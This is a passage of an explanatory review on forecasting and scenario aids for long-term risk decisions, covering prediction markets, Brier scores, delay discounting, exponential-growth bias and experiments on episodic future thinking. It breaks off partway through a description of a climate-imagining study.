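# Aids for imagining and forecasting distant outcomes in decisions about long-term risk

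## What the aids are and how their effects are measured

Aids for imagining and forecasting distant outcomes are tools and procedures that help people think about events years or decades away and decide what to do about them. They include markets in which people bet on future events, written scenarios, role-play exercises and computer models. Companies and governments have used several of them for decades, for example in corporate planning and climate policy. People concerned with the long-term risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too, but much of the best-controlled evidence on whether they work comes from research on climate change, health and finance.

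### Imagining, forecasting and deciding

An official who worries that AI systems might one day carry out a cyberattack on the power grid can imagine the event, including how it would start, who would notice and what would fail first. She can estimate its probability, say 5% within ten years. She can also decide whether to spend money on spare transformers now. These are separate tasks, though people often treat them as one, and someone can do well at one and badly at the others. The official could picture the blackout vividly without knowing how likely it is, or estimate its probability well without knowing what to prepare for. Even if she did both well, she would still have to weigh the cost of the transformers against other uses of the money.

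*Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* cites a similar taxonomy from psychology, which distinguishes between simulating an event, predicting it, identifying the intentions of the people involved and planning for it. Before a meeting, for example, a person might picture what could happen, judge whether it will go well, consider what the team wants and organise the steps needed to prepare.

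Specialists in futures work mostly care about the distinction between the first two tasks. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, calls them prediction, which aims at likely outcomes, and foresight, which explores a range of possible outcomes, including unexpected and desirable ones. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools, draws the same distinction between forecasting (what will probably happen) and scenario planning (what might happen, and what would drive the differences).

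### The aids

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Traders have a reason to buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and to sell if they think it is less likely, so the price moves with their combined opinion. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, are two of the largest.

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for a set of questions, and the organisers score those probabilities once the answers are known. Participants do not have to exchange money. Both aids require questions precise enough for someone to settle later with a yes or no, which rules out much of what people want to know about the distant future.

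A scenario describes a course of events that could lead from the present to some future state. Its writer usually does not claim that this course is the most likely one. Planners tend to write several scenarios, each based on different assumptions about technology, regulation or social trends, so that readers do not fixate on one.

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a scenario. A facilitator describes a situation, players take roles (a minister, the head of an AI company, a rival government) and decide what to do, and the facilitator works out what follows and describes the next situation. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods for thinking about AI, Avin (2024) says the strength of role-play is that participants explore futures together, and notes that the result depends heavily on their expertise and the facilitator's skill. He also argues that no existing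 tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that these methods are worth having because they widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing which ones to aim for or avoid.

A simulator is a computer model whose inputs a user changes to see the projected consequences. For example, a user can raise the carbon tax and watch how the temperature curve for 2100 changes. Pérez-Ortiz traces the idea to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that used early computer models to examine exponential growth in a world of finite resources. The user learns how the model behaves, but normally cannot check from inside the simulator whether the world behaves the same way.

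AI-assisted writing is the newest of these aids. A person describes a future, or a starting point, and a language model helps to write it out, adds detail or proposes alternatives. Pérez-Ortiz reports that such co-writing tools have shown promise in letting people without expert knowledge write stories about the future. Forethought sketches a more ambitious version in which software plays all the roles in a scenario, runs it hundreds of times and reports which outcomes recur and which decisions they depended on. The group acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a coherent story may capture no real dynamics.

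### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. That price is usually read as a 30% chance that the event will happen. Someone who believes the chance is 40% keeps buying at 30 cents because they expect an average payout of 40 cents, while someone who believes it is 20% keeps selling because they expect to pay out only 20 cents on average. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

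Why should that point be the average belief? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which it is. They assume traders with logarithmic utility, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to a person the more she already has. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q*, facing a price *p*, then buys

*w*(*q* − *p*) / *p*(1 − *p*)

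contracts, and sells if the figure is negative. Give two traders 100 dollars each and beliefs of 40% and 20%. At 30 cents one of them wants to buy about 48 contracts and the other wants to sell about 48, so the market clears at exactly their mean belief. If the more confident trader had three times the money, it would clear at 35 cents, because the price is an average weighted by wealth.

The economist Charles Manski had objected that nothing guarantees this result. His counterexample assumes that traders care only about expected winnings and stake everything they have. At a price of 30 cents, a dollar buys 3.3 contracts, but a seller must put up 70 cents per contract, so a dollar covers only 1.4. Supply therefore meets demand only if buyers hold 30% of the money and sellers hold 70%. The price shows only that traders with 30% of the money think the event is more than 30% likely, and the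 average belief of all traders could be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as an extreme case. When they modeled traders with ordinary caution about risk and opinions spread over ten percentage points, price and mean belief typically differed by no more than about one point. The gap grew as opinions spread further apart, and it was largest for prices near zero or one dollar.

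Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A market price can measure traders' beliefs perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of US presidential contracts that traded near 62 cents on election night in 2024. In a calibrated market, contracts at that price pay out about 62% of the time. Testing this requires many settled contracts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) both found that calibration varies with the kind of contract and the time left to run.

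### Scoring a forecast

The most common score in forecasting research is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. Researchers average the score over many questions because even a good forecaster can score badly on a single question.

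Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, a forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100% or hedges at 60%, it is 0.20. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* points out that if the plain gap were scored instead of its square, she would do best by rounding every forecast to 0 or 100%.

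The Brier score depends on more than calibration. If it rains on three days out of ten and a forecaster says 30% every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She scores 0.21. To do better, she has to tell the wet days from the dry ones, which statisticians call resolution. Kolassa breaks the score down into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how hard the questions were. In his worked example of 64 forecasts, these are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, for a score of 0.199 (the parts are rounded). Because of the difficulty term, we can't tell much about who forecasts better by comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions.

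Older figures may use a different scale from modern ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones for a yes-or-no question.

### What studies measure

Researchers who test an aid have to choose what to record, and the choice largely settles what they can conclude.

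| Outcome | What a study records |
|---|---|
| Detail and range of what people imagine | How specific or vivid a description is; how many different outcomes a person lists |
| Psychological closeness | How near and relevant to oneself the event feels (its opposite is psychological distance) |
| Accuracy | Brier scores and calibration, once the events have or have not happened |
| Stated belief | Agreement with statements about the risk, or a probability the person gives for it |
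| Policy support | Agreement with named measures, such as a higher tax |
| Costly action | Money, time or effort a person actually gives up |

Of the responses in the table, vividly imagining a danger does not always lead a person to feel it as close, and the same is true of each later step, from feeling it as close to believing in it, supporting a policy and acting. A detailed story may describe something very unlikely, so more vivid imagining can go with worse forecasts. A person may feel a danger as close and still think nothing can be done about it. A person can also believe in a risk without knowing which policy would reduce it. Agreeing with a policy in a questionnaire takes almost no effort, so people who agree may not act.

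Accuracy is somewhat separate from the other effects, because an aid can improve forecasts that nobody uses. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished the quality of weather forecasts, which is how well they match events, from their value, which is the benefit decision-makers get by using them. A high-quality forecast has no value in this sense if everyone would have done the same without it.

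One large climate experiment measured several of these outcomes on the same people. Its organisers randomly assigned participants in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control text, a passage from Dickens. They recorded belief on a scale from 0 to 100, support for nine policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also have trees planted by doing an optional, tedious task, which involved screening numbers for particular combinations. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which documents the data, gives a separate reason for including each measure, and explains that the tree task was included because fighting climate change takes real effort. According to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, belief averaged 85.7%, policy support 72.2% and willingness to share 56.9%. The differences are suggestive,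 but the measures use different questions and are not strictly comparable. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* provides stronger evidence that an intervention can affect these outcomes differently. It reports that a message about working together made people more willing to share information but reduced the number of trees they planted.

### Reading the size of an effect

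Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out a group's answers are. If answers on a 100-point belief scale have an SD of 20 points, an aid that raises the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD.

Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are easier to picture as percentiles. When the comparison group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the person in the middle is at the 50th percentile. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves that person to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.38 SD to about the 65th. The first shift is too small to notice in any individual, but it could still matter if a cheap aid reached millions of people.

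An average effect of 0.1 SD may mean that everyone moved slightly, or that most people stayed put while a few changed their minds. The same 2-point change is also a larger effect in SDs among people who already agree with one another, because their answers vary less. The percentile measures a person's position among other respondents, not whether their beliefs came closer to the truth.

### What each kind of study can show

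A before-and-after study surveys the same people before and after they use an aid, with no comparison group. This design can detect a change in answers but cannot establish that the aid caused it, because participants may also have read the news between surveys, thought harder because of the first questionnaire, or talked to one another.

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the aid or to a comparison condition. News and questionnaires then affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from the aid. The comparison condition determines what that difference can show. If the comparison group reads a passage of Dickens, people who use a climate simulator may end up more concerned merely because the simulator contains facts about the climate. To learn whether the interactive format adds anything, researchers need a comparison group that reads the same facts on a page.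 Trials also tend to measure effects within the hour, but a decision about a long-term risk may come years later.

A track record compares past forecasts or prices with what happened. It is the only direct evidence of accuracy, and it does not exist yet for questions about 2050. It also does not show whether seeing the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. A case report describes what happened when a particular organisation used an aid. It can show that a result is possible and how it came about, but nobody knows what the organisation would have done without the aid. People also seldom write up exercises that led to nothing.

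When an outcome is measured by what people say, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 52 studies in which experimenters deliberately hinted at the result they hoped for. On average, the hints shifted answers by 0.21 SD in that direction, enough to move a person at the median to about the 58th percentile. The effect varied widely, and in some settings the authors would expect hints to shift answers the opposite way.

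Other work is more reassuring about demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected. On average, this information did not change the results, and even paying respondents to give the expected answers did not consistently produce an effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

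It is less certain how far this reassurance applies to the aids. Mummolo and Peterson note that theory predicts weak demand effects in an anonymous online survey, because respondents see one version of the material and never meet the researcher. In a tabletop exercise, by contrast, players spend hours with organisers who are usually plainly concerned about the risk, and then fill in a form asking whether they are now more concerned themselves. A small rise in stated concern on that form is weak evidence that the exercise changed their views. If the same people gave up money or a weekend, that would be harder to explain as politeness.

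## Why distant outcomes are hard to reason about

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why people find distant outcomes hard to reason about. Some concern how much people care about later outcomes, and others concern how well they can picture or estimate them. The evidence is much stronger for some reasons than for others.

### Delay discounting

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Researchers measure this tendency, called delay discounting, by offering a person a series of choices, such as $5 today or $10 in two weeks, and varying the smaller sum until the person has no preference. If that happens at $6, the person values $10 in two weeks as much as $6 today.

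Economists usually model discounting as compound interest in reverse. An amount *A* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

*A* × e⁻ʳᵗ

where *r* is the person's yearly discount rate. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, calculate that at a rate of 10%, 1 dollar in ten years is worth about 37 cents today. At the same rate, 1 dollar in 50 years is worth less than a cent. Someone who discounts like this may care very little about the 2070s, but she is consistent. If two rewards both move further away by the same amount, they lose the same proportion of their value, so she never changes her mind about which she prefers.

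Real people often do change their minds. The psychologist George Ainslie observed that animals, like humans, tend to choose the larger of two rewards when both are far off and the smaller one when it is close at hand. He explained this with hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply at first and then levels off. The usual formula is

*A* / (1 + *kt*)

where a higher *k* means steeper discounting. The table compares an exponential discounter (*r* = 15%) with a hyperbolic one (*k* = 0.2). Each can have 60 dollars or wait five more years for 100.

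| Reward | Present value, exponential | Present value, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dollars now | 60 | 60 |
| 100 dollars in 5 years | 47 | 50 |
| 60 dollars in 10 years | 13 | 20 |
| 100 dollars in 15 years | 11 | 25 |

An exponential discounter and a hyperbolic discounter both choose 60 dollars now over 100 dollars later. When the same choice is ten years away, the exponential discounter still prefers the 60 dollars, but the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100 and then takes the 60 when the time comes.

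Precautions against a long-term risk cost money now and bring their benefits later, so a hyperbolic discounter can sincerely intend to fund them in a future budget and keep putting it off. She still gives the distant future some weight, since her formula values 100 dollars in 50 years at about 9 dollars, while the exponential formula values it at 6 cents.

Many studies have found delay discounting, but its strength varies. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies of ways to weaken it. They report that people differ consistently enough for some psychologists to call discounting a personality trait, and that smokers, for example, discount more steeply than non-smokers. Yet the same person's rate shifts with the situation. Newall and Peacey add that people's choices depend on how an experimenter describes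 the rewards, and that some contexts reverse the usual preference for sooner ones.

These experiments are harder to apply to a risk like a blackout in 2050. Participants choose between sums of money for themselves, often hypothetical, and the longest delay in many of the studies is 25 years. An official deciding about the power grid weighs harm to other people, some not yet born, and her discount rate for her own money may be a poor guide to how she weighs that harm.

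### Construal level theory

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, propose that people think more abstractly about things that are further from their direct experience. The distance can be temporal, spatial, social (a stranger rather than a friend) or hypothetical (an unlikely event rather than a likely one). A year before a friend's wedding, for instance, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before she might think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If the theory is right, officials may think about a distant AI risk as "loss of control" without asking who has the authority to switch a system off.

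In the classic test (Liberman and Trope, 1998), 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Those who imagined doing the activities next year chose more abstract descriptions. The effect was 0.92 SD, enough to move a person at the median to the 82nd percentile.

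Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), as part of a project with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants, 2,941 of whom took part in the version about time. On average, participants chose 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 SD (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.16), less than a tenth of the original effect. Distance in space and low likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more positive.

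Earlier research had looked favorable, with a 2015 meta-analysis finding a medium-sized effect across many published experiments. But those experiments had a median of only 70 participants, and Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study would need nearly 5,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 SD. Small studies tend to be published when they happen to find a large effect. A later reanalysis that corrected for this kind of bias put the average effect near zero.

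Defenders of the theory have responded to the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes the replication's result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a reanalysis and a new study that both find an effect of time. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* also finds one when the same people judge both near and distant events. These results make the effect more plausible, but the criticisms don't easily explain why it was so small in the large project. The estimate stayed at 0.08 SD when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 21.5% of participants in the time experiment who failed a comprehension question. They also found no sign that it depended on country or language.

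In a separate check by the project, people rated next year as feeling 0.98 SD more distant than tomorrow. The commentary objects that this did not check the exact instructions used in the experiments. Even so, people can apparently feel that something is far away without thinking about it much more abstractly, so an aid that makes an event feel closer may not make their plans more concrete. Both the original experiment and the replication compared tomorrow with next year, so they don't show what happens over decades.

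### Imagination built from memory

People seem to imagine future events by recombining pieces of events they remember. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed this in 2007, partly because some people with amnesia struggle to imagine the future as well as to recall the past. That same year, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach. Four gave fragmented descriptions with much less detail than those of healthy people.

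This finding has not replicated consistently. In 2010, Larry Squire and colleagues described patients with hippocampal damage who could imagine future events normally. But the disagreement is mostly about what the hippocampus does, and other evidence suggests that people draw on memory to imagine the future. For example, healthy people tend to report clearer images when they set a future event in a familiar place.

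If imagination works this way, people have little material for imagining an event without precedent. Someone picturing a flood can draw on floods she has seen, but an official picturing an AI system attacking the power grid might draw on an ordinary blackout or a film. Her picture could be vivid and still omit whatever would be new about the attack. This is an inference from how people imagine ordinary events, which the amnesia studies did not test.

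People may also stop imagining the future too soon. Newall and Peacey propose a model in which people simulate the future step by step, starting from the present, and ignore whatever lies beyond the point they reach. Someone who stops early would seem to discount the future steeply, even if she cared a great deal about later outcomes, because she never considers them. As an illustration, they cite a study in which participants completed a story about a man who wakes up and begins to think about his future. Heroin addicts wrote about the next nine days on average, and a matched comparison group wrote about the next 4.7 years. Even 4.7 years is short for someone planning for 2050. The model is theoretical, but experimenters can test its implication that picturing later events in detail (episodic future thinking) should make people more patient.

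### Exponential growth

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, so it grows 64-fold. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining the same amount as in the first four months expects it to grow only 7-fold. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate exponential growth bias.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated in 1975. They showed participants a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. If the trend continues, the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

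Wagenaar's later work suggested that people do worse than if they simply added the same amount each time. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* models people as using a constant growth rate but taking in only a fraction of the true exponent, typically less than a fifth. On a simple version of that model, someone who took in a fifth would expect the quantity that grows 64-fold to grow about 2.3-fold. Giving people longer series of numbers did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that descending series helped, but even then only about a quarter of participants given numbers extrapolated them correctly.

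Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists increasingly cited once COVID-19 arrived. The task also has an obvious problem, because participants had no need to infer exponential growth from five numbers and might reasonably have assumed that a government would act before pollution rose another 150-fold.

Later studies avoid part of this problem by telling people the growth rate or asking about growth that has already happened. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011),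 most participants made a similar error over a much longer period, expecting retirement savings to grow in a straight line for 40 years.

People's estimates of exponential growth depend heavily on how the growth is described. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares people who were given a disease's daily growth rate with people who were given the equivalent doubling time. Among those told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% underestimated the eventual total of about a million, and the median answer was 15,000. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, 67% underestimated it, and the median was 256,000. Both groups underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease even more. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would have prevented about 986,000 cases, but the median answer was 8,600 in the growth-rate group and 82,000 in the doubling-time group. This error seems especially relevant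 to policy because people who make it will undervalue acting early.

Logarithmic scales, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, also help with prediction. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the pandemic. Their underestimates were worst on ordinary scales, and some predictions on logarithmic scales were close to the target. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) studied 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. Mathematical knowledge reduced the error. Underestimating exponential growth is among the best replicated of the difficulties described here, and among the easiest to reduce.

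People who correct for their tendency to underestimate exponential growth still don't know whether a trend will continue. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places him at the start of a long argument about technological change that now divides people who think about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that a steeper one replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the continuation of current trends as likely but not guaranteed. Forecasts of AI in 2040 can be badly wrong because they underestimate exponential growth or because they extrapolate it for too long.

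### Accumulation

A bathtub keeps filling for as long as water runs in faster than it drains out. If 10 liters a minute flow in and 5 flow out, turning the tap down to 8 only slows the rise, and the level keeps rising until the inflow falls to 5. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere in roughly the same way, so their concentration keeps rising even as emissions fall, until emissions match the rate at which oceans and plants remove the gases.

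Many people misunderstand how quantities accumulate over time. For a 2007 article, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sketch the emissions that would make the concentration of carbon dioxide level off. In the experiments, 84% drew paths that violated the principles of accumulation. A common mistake was to assume that emissions and concentration have the same shape, so that if one levels off, the other must have too.

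Sterman and other researchers have found the same error in simpler problems. In one, people see a graph of customers entering and leaving a shop. Most can tell when the most people entered, but fewer than half can tell when the most people were inside. So the MIT students probably weren't just confused about climate science. Wording and format affect how many people succeed, so the 84% shouldn't be taken as a fixed rate.

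This mistake makes waiting look safer than it is. Someone who thinks the concentration falls as soon as emissions do will expect to be able to fix the problem quickly once it becomes serious.

### The conjunction fallacy

The chance that two events both happen is never greater than the chance of either one. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people easily violate this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

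They found a similar effect among 115 people attending a forecasting congress in 1982, many of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Because the groups were separate, no individual gave inconsistent estimates. Mentioning the invasion probably gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of.

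Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times but disagree about what it means. Some participants may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer found that far fewer people make the error when the question asks how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The forecasters' result is harder to attribute to wording, because nobody in that study saw the two options side by side.

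The conjunction fallacy matters for long-term risk because stories about the future have many steps. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds each step convincing may well estimate it much higher. But a low probability for one scenario doesn't mean that the outcome is unlikely, because there may be other ways to reach it. If five independent routes to a disaster each have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one leads to disaster is about 41%.

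### Slow feedback and large numbers

US rain forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and they are among the best-calibrated forecasters studied. This feedback is probably one reason, although they also have good computer models and a lot of data. In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested feedback more directly. They asked people to make 200 probability judgements per session, then showed them how well calibrated they had been. Participants improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over to some related tasks but not to others, so practice on questions that are resolved quickly may not help with those that take much longer.

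Someone who forecasts events decades away gets little feedback, and what she gets is hard to interpret. Suppose an expert gives 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each of happening within ten years, so she expects about two to happen. If the true chance is 20% each, there is still about a one-in-five chance that no more than two will happen, so she could wait ten years and see no sign of her error. Precautions make outcomes even harder to interpret. If a government prepares for an attack and none occurs, the preparation may have deterred one, or nobody may have been planning one.

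People also have trouble taking the size of an outcome into account. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers for saving 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were $80, $78 and $88. Economists have argued about this result ever since. Many later surveys find that people offer more to prevent a larger harm, but the increase is usually much smaller than the difference in size would suggest.

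Distant outcomes may be hard to reason about partly because they can involve very large numbers. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found in four studies that people struggle to grasp the difference between millions and billions in government budgets, and that they understand the figures better in thousands or less. The same difficulty could distort judgements about catastrophes, though these studies tested budgets rather than deaths. A 1% chance of a billion deaths means a thousand times as many expected deaths as a 1% chance of a million, but someone to whom both numbers simply sound enormous would have little reason to treat the two risks differently.

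### What each aid could ease or worsen

Different aids help with different difficulties, and an aid that eases one can make another worse. The table lists the expected effects, based on these mechanisms.

| Aid | Could ease | Could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Lack of feedback, when contracts settle soon | Delay discounting, because distant contracts tie up traders' money |
| Forecasting tournament | Lack of feedback; conjunction errors, if people estimate each step separately | Neglect of distant or unprecedented events that no one can score soon |
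| Scenario | Shortage of material for imagining; abstract thinking | The conjunction fallacy |
| Tabletop exercise | Shortage of material, by giving players an experience to remember | The conjunction fallacy, if one session comes to stand for the future |
| Simulator | Errors about exponential growth and accumulation | Overconfidence in trends that the model assumes will continue |
| AI-assisted writing | Shortage of material | The conjunction fallacy, because adding plausible detail becomes effortless |

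Prediction market prices for distant outcomes could be far below the outcomes' probabilities, unless the exchange pays interest or traders earn some other return. To someone who discounts at 10% a year, a contract that is certain to pay 1 dollar in 20 years is worth only about 15 cents today. Forecasting tournaments that don't require people to stake money avoid this problem, but a forecast about an outcome 20 years away still can't be scored until then.

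The conflict is harder to avoid with scenarios, because the details that help readers imagine an unfamiliar event also make the story less probable and more convincing. Planners could ask readers to estimate the probability of each step. But planners tend to write several scenarios, and people who judge several possibilities separately often give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

Simulators have the clearest advantage because a computer does the arithmetic that people get wrong. A user can reduce emissions and see the atmospheric concentration keep rising. Logarithmic scales improve predictions of exponential growth, but they can lead people to misdescribe what a graph shows, so a designer may need to show a linear scale as well. None of these aids makes anyone care more about people who will be alive in 2075, except perhaps by making their situation easier to imagine.

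## Experiments on imagining a future event vividly

If people neglect the distant future partly because they cannot picture it, helping them picture it should change how they value it. Psychologists have mostly tested this idea with episodic future thinking, in which a person imagines a specific event in her own future as if she were living through it. Researchers later tested whether imagining events this way also changes how people see a risk or which policies they support.

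### Episodic future thinking and delay discounting

In *Putting prospection into practice*, Brown and Stein (2022) describe the usual procedure. An interviewer or an online survey asks participants for pleasant, realistic events that could happen at set times, such as three months or a year from now. Participants sum up each event in a line, such as a day at the beach with family, and then add details like who is there, what they see and hear, and how they feel. They describe the event in the present tense, and it should last less than a day. Then they do a delay discounting task. Before choosing between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in six months, for instance, they picture what they will be doing in six months.

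In many of these experiments, the comparison group describes a recent event, such as yesterday's lunch with a friend, in the same detail. If the people who imagine the future discount less, vivid personal detail alone cannot explain the difference. Looking ahead seems to matter too. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) found that, among 160 adults, those who imagined the future discounted less than those who described recent events. Matching the date of the imagined event to the date of the money made no difference. By contrast, when Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, asked people to recall past episodes, discounting fell on some measures and in some comparisons but not in others.

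Vividly imagining a future event reduced delay discounting in most experiments. Scholten and colleagues found a reduction in 20 of 24. Brown and Stein cite a later meta-analysis of 174 results from 48 articles, which found a medium-sized effect. In one typical experiment, Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters (2017), in *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, tested 44 people aged 13 to 16 both with and without the imagining. Discounting fell by 0.44 SD, measured against the spread of individual changes, so the figure is not comparable with a difference between two groups. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, suggest that the size of the effect varies partly because comparison groups do different things. The "recent" event that people recall for comparison can be one to 12 days old, and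 remembering it may lead some of them to think about the future too.

The count of 20 out of 24 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Half of the experiments had fewer than 32 participants, and the largest had 95, so selective publication may have inflated the record, as it probably did for construal level theory. In all but one experiment, the longest delay was two years or less. Some later studies used imagined events up to 25 years away, but Brown and Stein know of no research that systematically compares near events with distant ones.

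Most of the imagined events were also pleasant and personal, such as parties and holidays. The four experiments that did not find the expected reduction include one with unpleasant events and one with neutral events. The results conflict for unpleasant events, which matter most to someone who worries about a catastrophe. In the unpleasant-event experiment that Scholten and colleagues list, students at a Chinese university imagined events such as failing an exam and became less willing to wait for money. A replication that gave students more time to imagine found the same. But two other teams found that imagining unpleasant events made people more patient. Brown and Stein suggest that stress, which tends to increase discounting, may have affected the Chinese students, but they can't explain why participants in the other two teams' studies would not have felt it too.

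Greater patience about money does not always carry over to behavior. In the laboratory, smokers who imagined their future then smoked less. But in a 24-week trial with overweight adults at risk of diabetes, those who practiced episodic future thinking discounted future rewards less than the comparison group did, yet their weight loss and blood sugar improvement were no greater.

Participants in a delay discounting task are also told that the later reward will come. Someone deciding about a long-term risk doesn't know whether the event will happen, so it matters whether imagining the event changes how she judges the risk.

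### Imagining a terrorist attack or a flood

In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) tested this with terrorism. They randomly assigned 277 people in Norway to four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. Another imagined that the same thing could have happened on a past holiday. A third thought of three examples of terrorist attacks that might occur abroad, without placing themselves in the scene. The fourth did no exercise. Everyone then rated the risk of six kinds of attack, such as a bombing or a hijacking, from 1 to 7.

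People who imagined the future attack reported much more vivid thoughts (by 0.97 SD) than people who considered attacks in the abstract, but they did not rate the risk higher. The average risk rating was 2.67 for the imagined future attack, 2.58 for the imagined past attack, 3.05 for the abstract examples and 2.64 for no exercise. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Bø and Wolff suspected that news coverage had already given everyone a clear picture of terrorism, leaving little for the exercise to add, so they chose climate change for their next experiment. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), they asked 85 psychology students to imagine themselves in specific situations, such as driving onto a flooded road or bathing in a lake with dangerous bacteria. Another 85 thought in general terms about how often floods and extreme temperatures might occur in the future.

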